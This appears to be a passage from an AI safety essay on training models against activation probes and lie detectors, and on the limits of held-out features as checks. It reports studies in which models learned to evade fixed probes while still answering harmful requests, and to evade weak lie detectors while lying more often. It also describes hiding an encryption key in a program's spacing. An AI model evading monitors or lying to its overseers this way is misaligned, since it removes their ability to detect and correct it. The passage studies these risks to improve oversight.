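*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives some evidence on how training affects the features that remain. The researchers trained models against probes, small classifiers that detect a property such as harmfulness from a model's activations. When the probes stayed fixed, the models learned to avoid detection and kept answering harmful requests. When the researchers kept refitting the probes during training, harmful answers became much less common. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. After this training, new probes could still detect harmfulness about as well as before.

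For forecasts, the equivalent of refitting would be to keep asking people for new features as the model changes. But the researchers refitted their probes on examples already labelled harmful or benign, and nobody has such labels for D*. The accuracy of the training signal matters too. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that researchers at FAR, an AI safety organisation, trained models against lie detectors. When the detectors caught less than about 70% of lies, models could learn to evade them and lied more than 85% of the time. When they caught more than about 80%, models lied less than 25% of the time. People's forecasts of unfamiliar features could easily be less accurate than such a threshold requires.

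Held-out features also become less useful as they are used. If the authority changes its training whenever one looks wrong, it is selecting for models that pass, just as it would if it chose among imitators by their test scores. It then needs new features for the final check. Held-out features are also coarse. Using twenty features for training and another twenty for checking would leave at least 960 bits of the pump program unconstrained, and an encryption key hidden in the program's spacing might not change any of the forty features.
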